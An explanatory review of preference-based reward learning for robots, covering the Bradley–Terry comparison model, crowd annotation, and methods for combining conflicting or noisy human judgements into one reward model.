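# Combining the conflicting preferences of many people into one robot reward model

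## How a robot learns a reward from human comparisons

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot a task from people's judgements of its behaviour. People watch pairs of short recordings of the robot and choose the one they prefer in each pair. A program fits a scoring function to their answers, and the robot practises until its behaviour scores well. Most work on the method assumes that all the answers come from one person, or at least from people who share one goal. In practice, the answers often come from many people, who may want different things from the robot. Roboticists have no settled way to build one scoring function from such answers, or to decide when one is not enough.

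### Rewards, and why people compare

A state is a full description of the robot and its surroundings at one moment, and an action is a control input, such as a command to a joint. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a short piece of one. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions. A reward function assigns a number to behaviour. In an example from *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a robot reaching for an object on a desk earns positive reward for getting close and negative reward for hitting obstacles. Reinforcement learning methods adjust the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward.

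A designer usually writes the reward by hand, which is hard for many chores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. For example, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, show a simulated two-legged walker that earned the maximum score on a standard benchmark while walking on one leg. They trained it to walk on both legs using 200 comparisons from a person.

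A person could instead show the robot what to do, but this is awkward with a many-jointed arm, and people do not always demonstrate what they want. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites a driving study which suggests that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. People could also give numerical scores, but Christiano and colleagues found consistent comparisons much easier to get than consistent scores. However, each comparison carries very little information, at most one bit.

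### The loop

Christiano and colleagues set out the procedure that *PEBBLE* and many later papers build on. The procedure starts with an untrained policy that acts more or less at random.

1. The robot runs its current policy and records trajectories.
2. A program picks pairs of segments, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to an annotator: a person, or a program standing in for one. The annotator answers which segment is better.
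3. The program fits a reward model, usually a neural network, to all the answers so far.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise the reward model's output.
5. The improved policy produces new segments, and the questions start again.

People need to keep comparing the robot's behavior throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the goal, because the policy later reached situations that no annotator had judged. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it played the same volley over and over.

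The method required modest human effort. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and between half an hour and five hours per task. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. In under an hour, the researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no reward function.

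*PEBBLE* made each human answer more useful. The robot first explores without a task, earning reward only for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first clips show movement varied and coherent enough for a person to judge. Each time the reward model changes, the program also rescores all of the robot's past experience so that it stays usable. On six simulated manipulation tasks, Lee and colleagues matched the performance of reinforcement learning with the true reward, although a script answered the comparisons using that same reward.

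Choosing good questions also saves effort. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on resampled versions of the same answers and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. The models can disagree widely even when only one person has answered. Bıyık and colleagues showed that a popular alternative criterion can rate a comparison of two identical trajectories as the best possible question, since either answer is equally likely. Their replacement favours questions whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person can give easily.

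The approach is still in use, and researchers are still trying to reduce the human effort it requires. *SENIOR* (2025) identifies the amount of feedback required as a remaining obstacle and selects pairs of segments with clear, differing motion, which people find easier to compare. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks annotators to give a reason for each preference, such as safety or smoothness, so that each answer provides more information.

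### From answers to a reward model

Fitting a reward model to comparisons requires a formula that turns rewards into a predicted answer. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R(A) for the reward model's total over segment A, summed over its time steps. The probability that the annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

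The predicted chance that a person prefers one segment to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, just as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Adding the same constant to every segment's reward therefore changes no prediction, so comparisons of equally long segments cannot determine the reward's zero point.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer that the annotator chose:

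loss = −Σ ( μ(A) · log P(A ≻ B) + μ(B) · log P(B ≻ A) )

The sum runs over all the comparisons in the dataset. If the annotator chose A, then μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. These values are swapped if the annotator chose B.

Suppose the model currently gives R(A) = 2 and R(B) = 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the annotator chooses A is 0.73. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes to narrow the gap almost three times as strongly.

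Christiano and colleagues adjusted the predictions by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make slips even when one clip is obviously better. In the example, this moves the prediction from 0.73 to 0.71. The adjustment matters most at the extremes, where it keeps predictions from going above 0.95 and so limits the loss from one contrary answer to about 3.0.

### Ties, rankings and ratings

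Annotators may also rate two segments as equally good. Each segment then gets half a vote (μ is 0.5 for both), and the loss is smallest when the model gives both segments the same reward. Christiano and colleagues treated "can't tell" differently from a tie and left those comparisons out of the dataset.

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses the Plackett–Luce model for rankings of several trajectories. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks a favourite from the whole set, then from what remains, and so on. The probability of picking a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward. For three trajectories with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the best one comes first with probability 0.67 and the middle one then beats the worst with probability 0.73, so the full order has probability 0.49. With only two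 trajectories, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

A rating judges one segment alone. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses good/bad labels and sets the probability of "good" to the logistic function of the segment's average reward, so a segment with an average reward of zero is equally likely to get either label. Unlike a comparison, a rating depends on where zero lies, and two people with the same order of preference can still label a mediocre attempt differently because one of them is harder to please. Bıyık also describes finer-grained feedback. People can choose among three grades, such as bad, neutral and good, separated by thresholds on the reward, or use a slider to show how strongly they prefer one trajectory to another.

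### Linear rewards

Much robotics work uses something simpler than a neural network. A designer picks a handful of measurable features of a trajectory, for example a car's average speed and its distance from the nearest other car, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(trajectory) = w₁ · feature₁ + w₂ · feature₂ + …

The features are fixed in advance, and the answers determine only their weights. Because there are so few weights to learn, a robot can learn them from a few dozen answers or fewer, and it can track which weights remain plausible after each answer.

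A linear reward can represent only some preferences. In a mini-golf study with eight targets, Bıyık notes that a linear reward always has its maximum near a corner of the area the robot can reach, whichever target the user likes best. More features or a more flexible function would remove this limit but require more questions.

### Where the single person comes in

Each entry in the dataset used to compute the loss contains two segments and the answer, but not who gave it. The loss sums the answers in the same way whether one person gave a thousand or a thousand people gave one each, and a single R is fitted to all of them. Two people who give opposite answers about a pair add exactly as much to the loss as one person who calls that pair a tie twice.

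The omission did little harm in the 2017 experiments because the researchers had settled the goal beforehand. Several contractors labelled the same training run, and Christiano and colleagues list inconsistency between them as one possible reason why human answers sometimes did worse than scripted ones on the Atari games. But the contractors worked from written instructions. For the one-legged robot, moving to the right came first and height broke ties, while for a robot named Ant, standing upright came first. Annotators were expected to follow these criteria even if they preferred a low, careful crawl. Members of a household have no such instructions.

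According to Kim and colleagues, most studies still treat preferences as coming from a single distribution of annotators, and those that collect feedback from several users typically combine it to learn one policy.

The assumption can enter even without annotators. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a general-purpose reward model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. It uses comparisons because a failed attempt has no clear progress score but is easy to rank below a successful one. It builds these comparisons from the data, with no extra human labelling: a success ranks above a failure, a video that matches the instruction above a video of another task, and a video running forwards above one that partly rewinds. This seems harmless for an instruction such as "close the drawer", but for "put the banana away", whoever recorded the successful example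 has decided for everyone where the banana should go.

### A banana and three shelves

Myers and colleagues gave a real robot the task of placing a banana on one of three shelves. Fruit usually goes on the middle shelf, but that shelf is full, and forcing the banana in could knock other fruit down. The top shelf holds cooked meals and has some space, while the bottom shelf holds toys and has plenty.

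The robot could also carry the banana only as far as the kitchen counter and leave it there. This is partial completion. Nobody would say the banana is put away, but people may disagree about how much a half-finished job is worth. The top and bottom shelves are alternative targets, two end states that different people count as success, so people who disagree about them have different ideas of what finishing means.

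Two hypothetical members of a household, Ana and Ben, each have a linear reward with the same three features: whether the banana is on a shelf, next to the meals, and next to the toys. Ana's weights are 1, 1 and −3, and Ben's are 2, −1 and 0.

| Where the banana ends up | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Top shelf, with the meals | 2 | 1 |
| Bottom shelf, with the toys | −2 | 2 |
| Counter | 0 | 0 |

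Under the Bradley–Terry model, Ana picks the top shelf over the bottom one 98% of the time, and Ben does so 27% of the time. Ana would also rather have the banana on the counter than among the toys, while Ben likes the counter least. If each of them answers the top-or-bottom question once, the pooled dataset will probably contain two contradictory triples, although neither person has made a mistake. A model with one R can represent this contradiction only as one person wavering between the shelves.

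There are five main views on what to do about this, and some methods draw on more than one of them.

1. Disagreement is mostly error around a goal that people share, so the thing to do is find the mistaken answers and correct or discount them.
2. Any single reward for people who want different things is a compromise, whether or not someone chose it, and designers should therefore choose it deliberately, for example with a voting rule or by looking at how the worst-off person fares.
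3. Answers come from a small number of preference types, such as top-shelf people and bottom-shelf people, and each type should have a reward of its own.
4. The reward should record the disagreement as uncertainty, which would let a robot that does not know whose kitchen it is in act cautiously or ask.
5. One reward model should take the user as an input, so that the same banana on the same shelf scores differently for Ana and for Ben.

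## What people disagree about when they judge the same robot task

Ana and Ben disagree about which shelf is right for the banana, and about whether the counter is better than the shelf they like less. People who judge real robots consider both questions, and they also care how the robot carries out the task. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared pairs of robot attempts and wrote down why they preferred one, and their notes include examples of all three concerns.

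### Unfinished jobs, different targets and manner

In one trial, neither attempt got a cloth onto a screwdriver. The evaluator gave both the same progress score but preferred the one that left the cloth near a banana, because the other left it near neither object. Someone else could reasonably call both attempts failures. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove. If the instruction had been to put the pepper on a shelf, the researchers would count this as partial progress, since the robot did handle the pepper. But a half-finished job can be worse than none, because the person who wanted the pepper on the shelf would now have to take it out of the pot.

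People can also disagree about which end state counts as success. In another RoboArena trial, the robot took an object out of a bowl in both attempts and earned full marks each time. The evaluator preferred the attempt in which it set the object down on the table next to the bowl, calling this "the more natural thing to do". *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a household example in which a mug anywhere on the table satisfies most people, but someone who protects their furniture wants it on a coaster.

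People can also disagree about where an idle robot should wait. *Don't Park There!* (Bryant, Sadhwani and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as a balance between being easy to reach and staying out of the way, and people can strike that balance differently.

Finally, two attempts can reach the same result in different ways. One RoboArena evaluator preferred a robot that hesitated and then moved quickly to one that was sluggish throughout, although both succeeded. People also disagree about care and side effects. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) shows a robot spilling some nuts as it pours them from a cup onto a plate. A person in a hurry may not mind, but the person who has to sweep up probably will. These kinds of disagreement overlap, since the spilled nuts are both a side effect of the pouring and part of how the table ends up.

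Separating these disagreements helps because they show up in different comparisons. People who differ only over unfinished jobs rank all finished attempts the same way, so a dataset of only finished attempts can't reveal the difference. People with different targets give opposite answers about two finished attempts. Differences over manner can appear even when both attempts end identically, and they often involve a trade-off, such as pouring faster but spilling a few more nuts on the floor.

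### RoboArena

Atreya and colleagues built RoboArena to rank generalist policies, which try to follow plain-language instructions in new settings. In each trial, a central server gave an evaluator two policies picked at random from a pool of seven, without revealing which they were. The evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction and ran both policies on the same robot arm, one after the other, matching the starting conditions as closely as possible.

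The evaluator then scored each attempt's progress from 0 (no progress) to 100 (task done), chose the better attempt, and wrote a reason for the choice. Evaluators decided for themselves what made an attempt better. They made 612 comparisons in total.

In 11% of the comparisons, or about 67, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores. The evaluator either scored the two attempts equally but still preferred one, or preferred the attempt with the lower score. A reward model trained on progress alone would miss or contradict these preferences.

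Atreya and colleagues print seven of the written reasons, all from trials with equal scores. The cloth and the bowl are two of them, and the other five concern how the robot did the task. For example, one evaluator preferred a policy that went straight for a drawer and closed it to one that got distracted by some plastic food on the way. Another marked a policy down because it kept grabbing a cup it had already put on the table. Such reasons are unsurprisingly common here, because equal scores rule out most differences in how much of the task got done. The seven examples are therefore weak evidence of which disagreements are most common overall.

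#### The ranking model

RoboArena extends the Bradley–Terry model to turn the comparisons into a ranking. The standard model gives each policy a single strength and assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions. But each evaluator chose their own task, and the task affects the result. If a task is so easy that both policies succeed, or so hard that both fail, the comparison provides little evidence about which is stronger. A policy may also be good at closing drawers and poor at everything else.

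The extended model assumes that each comparison belongs to one of several hidden groups of tasks. It doesn't use the instructions or any other description of the tasks, and it infers the groups from the preferences alone. The probability that policy A beats policy B is

P(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ · σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τₜ) · (1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τₜ))

Here σ is the logistic function, and the sum runs over the task groups t. Group t has difficulty τₜ and accounts for a share νₜ of the comparisons. Each policy has an overall strength θ and an adjustment ψ for each group, which is positive where the policy does better than expected from its overall strength. The first σ term is the chance that A solves the task, and the last bracket is the chance that B does not. A further term allows for ties.

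Suppose A has strength 1, B has strength 0, and neither has any adjustments. On a task of difficulty 0.5, A succeeds and B fails 39% of the time. On a very easy task, of difficulty −3, this happens only 5% of the time, because B nearly always succeeds too.

The researchers fitted the model by expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The program first estimates how likely each comparison is to belong to each group, given the current strengths and difficulties. It then adjusts the strengths and difficulties to fit the comparisons better, weighting each comparison by those estimates. The default is 60 groups, or about ten comparisons per group. Penalties on large strengths and adjustments limit how much the model fits noise.

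To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The researchers averaged the progress scores from all the attempts to get a reference ranking. The extended model's ranking was closer to this reference than those from the standard Bradley–Terry model and a conventional evaluation on 17 fixed tasks. But because the reference is based only on progress scores, this check can't show whether preferences contain useful information that progress scores leave out.

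The hidden groups are groups of tasks, and the model has no parameter for the evaluator. If one evaluator values speed and another values care, the model can only treat the difference as an effect of the task or as noise. More importantly, only one evaluator judged each trial, so the 11% figure shows that a person's preference can conflict with their own estimate of progress, but not that two people would have preferred different attempts.

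### How often people agree

Measuring agreement requires several people to judge the same recordings independently, and such measurements are scarce in robotics. A few studies come close to this and suggest that people do differ, but they don't provide an agreement rate that could be applied to household tasks.

*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,749 comparisons from crowd workers, who watched pairs of simulated attempts by six policies and chose the better one or called a tie. The researchers left out the ties and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with one strength per policy. The resulting ranking exactly matched the one they got when a vision-language model, an AI system that takes both images and text, scored progress.

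Viewers can disagree a lot about individual attempts and still produce a clear ranking of policies. If 60% of viewers prefer policy A's attempt to policy B's, A will almost certainly rank higher after a few thousand answers, yet two viewers picked at random will agree only 52% of the time. Jangir and colleagues found that annotations became more accurate when people had to explain their choices, but an annotation can be accurate only if the pair has a right answer.

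People can react differently to the same robot behaviour. *One Soy Latte for Daniel* (2024), a study of a robot waiter, compared a general stopping place with one personalised to the customer. Two customers found the general stopping place uncaring or "kinda rude", while two others thought it was "much faster". All four may have been right about what the robot did but wanted different things from a waiter. In interviews afterwards, seven of the ten groups of customers described the robot with words such as "smooth" or "friendly", and three found it "detached" or "artificial". These remarks show that opinions can split, but they come from too few people to show how often.

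Bryant and colleagues studied more people in a more realistic setting. Their 84 participants had lived with Amazon's Astro robot for at least two weeks before marking good and bad places for it to wait on a floor plan. Earlier work had treated keeping the main walking paths clear as the most important consideration. A model trained on the participants' markings predicted good waiting places significantly better than a method based only on walking paths.

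The result suggests that people's preferences overlap enough for one model to be useful across many homes, and that they agree on more than not wanting to trip over the robot. However, the participants judged the robot in their own homes, so the study doesn't show how often two people in the same home would choose the same spot. Designing a robot to serve both Ana and Ben would require that information.

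The instructions for generating scenarios in *RobotValues* (2026), a test of household robots, require that reasonable observers could disagree about what the robot should do. The resulting scenarios are useful for testing robots on hard cases, but they can't show how common such cases are.

Even a measured agreement rate would not directly show how much people's preferences differ, because people who want the same thing still make mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two people who share a reward function that scores one attempt 1 point higher than another would give the same answer only 61% of the time.

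### How general-purpose reward models settle the matter

Designers of general-purpose reward models usually choose one definition of progress for everyone, which decides in advance much of what people might disagree about.

Lee and colleagues trained their reward models to score the end of an attempt from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, and a 2 means a small, insufficient change. A 3 means good progress that violates a major requirement or several requirements, a 4 means the attempt misses a single minor requirement, and a 5 means it satisfies them all.

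Under this scale, a task the robot leaves unfinished never scores lower than one it didn't start. The mug gets a 5 with or without a coaster, unless the instruction mentions one. Speed and clumsiness affect the score only if they change the final state.

The researchers removed more of the disagreement when they prepared the data. They converted RoboArena's progress scores, rather than its preferences, to the five-point scale. They also used software to generate extra examples of failure from successful videos, and discarded the ambiguous ones. A person checked every example in the test set and threw out those whose score didn't seem justified. These steps make the labels cleaner, but they probably also remove many of the cases in which people would differ.

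A single scale has good practical advantages. In simulation, robots learned faster from a reward model that scored progress than from one that scored only success or failure. Lee and colleagues chose five levels because people can apply them more consistently than a continuous scale. On a real robot, training with their larger reward model raised the success rate at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person supplied the rewards. But few people would disagree about whether a drawer is open, so this result is little evidence that a single scale works for tasks with contested goals.

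Robometer, the reward model from Liang and colleagues, learns from comparisons as well as progress scores. When it compares two attempts at the same task, the training label marks the one with more progress as preferred, so these comparisons add no information about preferences that progress leaves out.

Robometer's training data includes RoboArena's progress scores, but its rule for building comparisons from them fails to reflect the evaluator's preference in the 11% of cases where preference and progress did not match. If the evaluator scored two attempts equally but preferred one, the rule produces no comparison. If the evaluator preferred the attempt with less progress, the rule ranks the other attempt higher.

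Liang and colleagues also treat progress in a successful demonstration as rising in proportion to time, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. If the banana passes over the counter halfway through a successful video, that moment counts as half done, whatever a user thinks of a banana on the counter. They also reduce each video to eight frames before comparing it with another, so that the model can't use length as a stand-in for quality. This is sensible if long videos merely tend to be bad ones, but it also removes most of the information about speed from the comparison.

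#### Comparing reward models with human judgements

Tian and colleagues tested how well three other reward models reproduce human judgements of RoboArena attempts. The first was trained on successful demonstrations and artificially altered versions of them. The second was GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model, prompted to score the videos. The third was a vision-language model trained specifically to predict progress. For each task, the researchers took every pair of attempts with different human scores and checked whether each reward model ranked the two attempts in the same order as the human scores.

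| Type of task | Pairs in the same order as the human scores |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 72–77% |
| Reorienting objects, pouring | low to mid 60s |
| Using tools | 52–62% |

Random guessing would get 50%, so the models were barely useful for judging tool use. Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of training data showing bad behaviour. In one video they describe, the robot was told to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards. Differences in taste can't explain this error, because the instruction explicitly ruled out the collision.

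The percentages are harder to interpret because the human ordering comes from one evaluator's progress scores, and nobody knows how closely a second evaluator would have matched it. If people agree less about tool use than about picking things up, some of the drop comes from their disagreement rather than from the models.

GPT-5 matched the human orderings better when the researchers also showed it videos of real failures, with descriptions of failure based on RoboArena evaluators' comments about the same tasks. The improvement could have come from the examples of failure or from the information about these evaluators' standards.

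#### Scoring success and preference separately

Li and colleagues' LIBERO-PeRM is a set of 312 simulated tasks, most of which pair an instruction such as "put the mug on the table" with a separate preference. Motion preferences concern how the robot moves, such as going faster or avoiding part of the table. Skill preferences concern how it performs a step, such as picking up a mug by its handle. User profiles describe the person, for example as someone who protects table surfaces, and affect which object or place the robot should choose. In a survey, 15 people rated the preferences 8.35 out of 10 on average for real-world plausibility.

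Each attempt gets a success mark of 0 or 1 and a preference mark of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1. The satisfaction score is the average of the two multiplied together, so a robot that respects the preference but doesn't finish the task gets nothing. The benchmark therefore gives no credit for partial completion. The strongest of six policies, π0.5, completed 97.6% of the tasks when there was no preference to follow. With preferences, and no training on them, it did as follows:

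| Kind of preference | Task success | Preference satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| Skill | 100% | 25.0% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% |

For motion and skill preferences, scoring task success and preference separately shows that the robot did the job but mostly not in the way the person wanted, which a success rate alone would hide. For user profiles, the two scores were identical for all six policies. When a preference determines which object or place is right, getting it wrong means failing the task. Separate scores can therefore handle disagreements about how a task is done, but people who want different end states disagree about what counts as success.

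Li and colleagues also gave the robot pairs of conflicting preferences. Task success fell from 73% to 66%, and satisfaction from 63% to 48%, even though the robot got credit for whichever preference it satisfied better. Under that rule, a robot that always followed one person's preference would get full credit, even if the other person was unhappy with the result. The benchmark does not test how a robot should weigh the two preferences or when it should ask.

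## First view: disagreement is error around a shared goal

If nearly everyone wants the same thing from a robot, two people who give opposite answers about a pair of clips can't both be right, and the sensible response is to find and correct the mistake. Many robot tasks are like this. Few people want a drawer left half open or a walking robot to fall over, but annotators differ in how closely they watch and how well they understand what they see.

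In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a simulated one-legged robot, and told them only that it should learn to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' answers contradicted a reward function written by experts. Some of the contradictions may reflect different ideas of a good backflip, but many are probably mistakes, since the students are unlikely to have wanted very different things and a short clip of a robot flailing halfway round is hard to judge.

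Independent errors also tend to cancel. If fifteen people each judge a pair correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 95% of the time. Pooling answers helps even when each pair gets only one. Suppose every annotator accidentally reverses 20% of their answers. A segment that people would otherwise choose 90% of the time then wins 74% of the time, and one that they would choose 60% of the time wins 56%. Both still win more than half the time, so with enough answers the accidents do not change which segment ranks higher.

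The hard part is getting enough answers. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests, a simulated walker trained on 500 answers scored 909 when 10% of the answers were wrong and 493 when 30% were wrong, even with a method designed to handle wrong answers. Doubling the number of answers raised the score at 30% wrong to 741. Most work that takes this view tries to get a good reward from fewer or worse answers.

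### Several labels for one comparison

One remedy is to ask several people about each pair and keep the most common answer, but a majority vote gives careful and careless people equal weight. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right 79% of the time, so the best annotator's answers alone would be more accurate, but without an answer key nobody knows which annotator that is.

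According to *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one of the earliest methods for this problem, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, uses expectation-maximization (EM) to estimate the true answers and each person's error rate together. But EM can settle on a poor solution if it starts from a poor guess. In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) proposed a more direct method, the spectral meta-learner, which estimates people's accuracy from how often they agree with each other.

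Write each answer as +1 if the person prefers the first segment and −1 if they prefer the second. The covariance of two people's answers measures how far the answers move together. If the first segment is the better one in half the pairs, and people's errors are independent, then

covariance(i, j) = (2pᵢ − 1) · (2pⱼ − 1)

where pᵢ is the share of pairs that person i judges correctly. The factor 2p − 1 is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and negative for someone who is usually wrong.

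In the example, the good annotator's factor is 0.8 and the other two annotators' factors are both 0.2. The covariance is therefore 0.16 between the good annotator and each of the others, and 0.04 between the other two. Someone who sees only the answers can work backwards from these covariances to the good annotator's factor, because 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 is 0.64, which is the square of 0.8.

With more people, there are more covariances than unknown factors, so the method finds the factors that best fit them all. It arranges the covariances in a square matrix and takes the leading eigenvector, which gives each person a weight. The products of pairs of these weights come closest to reproducing the matrix. The diagonal entries, which are each person's covariance with themselves, do not follow the formula, so Parisi and colleagues first replace them with values that do. This replacement matters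 when the crowd is small. With the original diagonal, the weights in the example would be roughly 1.3, 1 and 1, and the two weaker annotators would still outvote the better one.

The combined label for a pair is the sign of the weighted vote:

label = sign(v₁ · f₁ + v₂ · f₂ + …)

Here fᵢ is person i's answer and vᵢ is their weight. With weights in the proportion 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the good annotator outweighs the other two together, and the combined label is right 90% of the time.

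The method can go wrong if people share the same errors. If a bad camera angle misleads everyone in the same way, their agreement looks like accuracy. The method also needs most people to do better than chance, because reversing the sign of every weight fits the covariances equally well.

#### Crowd-PrefRL

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, applied the spectral meta-learner to comparisons of robot behaviour. They simulated annotators with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the 12–37% that an earlier study had found in people. They drew 100 random crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 annotators to judge clips of a simulated two-legged walker.

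The weighted labels had fewer errors than majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, mostly by up to 4 percentage points. In nearly all the crowds they also had fewer errors than the best individual annotator. The advantage over majority vote grew with the spread of error rates in the crowd, as expected, since equal weights are the right ones when everyone is equally reliable.

Chhan and colleagues also trained policies on labels from two crowds of 15 to see whether a few percentage points of accuracy matter. In the first crowd, the weighted labels were about 4 points more accurate than majority vote, and policies trained on the weighted labels scored higher on all three tasks tested: the walker, a four-legged walking robot and a running cheetah. On the two walking tasks, they came close to policies trained on perfect labels. In the second crowd, the two kinds of label were about equally accurate,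 and the policies' scores differed much less. The researchers' explanation is that small gains compound, because better labels early in training give a better reward, which gives a better policy.

The averages leave out the best two and worst two of every ten runs, so they describe typical results rather than the full spread. More importantly, the method requires every annotator to label every pair. Fifteen people who all judge one pair could have judged fifteen different pairs, and the experiments do not test which use of their time is better.

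#### Estimating reliability answer by answer

Zhang and Kashima (2021), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, designed a method for crowds in which each person answers only a few questions. They started from an older model called Crowd-BT, which gives each annotator a reliability q, the chance that they report the answer they should:

P(annotator chooses A) = q · P(A ≻ B) + (1 − q) · P(B ≻ A)

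Deep Crowd-BT uses a small neural network to estimate a separate q for every answer. The network's inputs are the annotator's identity, the answers other people gave about the same pair, and the current reward model's prediction. For example, if a trustworthy annotator chose B, another person's "tie" is more believable than another person's "A".

Zhang and Kashima tested the method on four Atari games with 2,500 simulated annotators, who answered at most 20 questions each and were right 70% of the time on average. It gave the best final scores on two games. On the other two, majority vote learned more slowly but reached similar final scores. On one of those, Breakout, a simplified version that used only the annotator's identity did slightly better than the full method, possibly because it was less prone to overfitting. So it seems useful to know who gave an answer, but the evidence that the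 extra inputs help is mixed.

### Making the reward model steadier

In many datasets each pair has only one label, and the records may not show who gave it. Voting is then impossible, but a designer can still limit the damage that inconsistent labels do to the reward model.

Xue, An and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, do this by restricting how much the reward can vary. Their reward model has two parts. An encoder turns each state and action into a bell curve over a hidden code, and a decoder turns a sample from that curve into a reward. The training loss has an extra term:

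loss = preference loss + φ · (divergence of the bell curve from a fixed standard one)

The extra term penalizes the model for treating two situations differently, so a few stray answers are not enough to make it do so. Designers normally keep such a penalty small so that it does not outweigh the data, but Xue and colleagues found that they needed a large one, with φ set to 100. On the cheetah task, increasing φ from 1 to 10 to 100 raised the score from about 200 to 400 to nearly 600. It also narrowed the range of predicted rewards, which does little harm because a policy depends on which rewards are higher, not on their absolute size.

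They also train several reward models and combine their predictions. In each situation, they give more weight to models whose bell curves are farther from the standard one, because a model that has learned nothing about the situation defaults to the standard curve. Simply averaging the predictions made training fluctuate severely.

Xue and colleagues tested their method with 100 scripted annotators. Some answered erratically, some paid more attention to the end of a clip, some called close pairs a tie, and each reversed up to 20% of their answers. On the walker, the standard algorithm, *PEBBLE*, scored about half as well with these annotators as with a perfect one. Adding the new reward model restored almost the full score. It also enabled a four-legged robot that had failed to learn a workable walk to learn a nearly optimal one. Performance recovered almost completely on pressing a button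 and hammering, and improved on sweeping an object into place. The advantage over *PEBBLE* was clear with ten annotators and larger with a hundred.

Although the title refers to diverse preferences, all 100 annotators worked from the same reward function and differed only in how they made mistakes. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this, describing methods that capture people's different intentions as a separate line of work. If half the answers had come from people like Ana and half from people like Ben, the penalty might well have produced a steady reward, but a robot trained on it could still put the banana on a shelf that half the household dislikes.

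RIME, Cheng and colleagues' method, leaves out answers whose probability under the current reward model is too low, and reverses any with a probability below one in a thousand. With 100 answers from the five students, RIME taught the simulated robot to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed *PEBBLE*. This is one of the few results here based on answers from real people. Cheng and colleagues also say that Xue and colleagues' approach required about 100 times as many labels as their own experiments.

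Filtering is risky because the current reward model determines which answers will train the next one, so an early mistake can make it reject good answers. RIME reduces this risk by training the reward model, before any human answers arrive, to predict the exploration reward that *PEBBLE* uses in its first phase.

### A trust weight for each annotator

RIME evaluates each answer separately, so it can miss a pattern in one person's answers. Someone who has mixed up the two buttons will be wrong nearly every time. If the program reverses that person's answers, they are as informative as those of someone who is nearly always right.

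Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, built a method around this idea, called TriTrust-PBRL. It learns one reward function for everyone and a trust weight α for each annotator. The probability that annotator k prefers A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = σ(αₖ · (R(A) − R(B)))

where σ is the logistic function. With α equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With α at 0, the annotator's answers are coin tosses. With α below 0, the annotator tends to prefer whichever segment has the lower reward.

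#### How the weights move

The program learns the reward and the weights together by gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss. Write Δ for R(A) − R(B), and let y be 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if they chose B. The slope of the loss with respect to the trust weight, for one answer, is

slope = (σ(αₖ · Δ) − y) · Δ

Gradient descent moves the weight in the opposite direction to the slope. Suppose Δ is 1, which means the reward model favours A. Suppose also that the annotator's weight is 0, which makes the predicted chance of A 0.5. If the annotator chooses A, the slope is −0.5 and the weight rises. If they choose B, the slope is +0.5 and the weight falls. Someone who usually agrees with the reward model therefore gains a positive weight, and someone who usually disagrees gets a negative one.

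For someone who guesses, the two effects cancel on average. If a guesser has a weight of 1, the predicted chance of A is 0.73, but they choose A only half the time. The average slope is then 0.23, which pulls the weight back towards zero.

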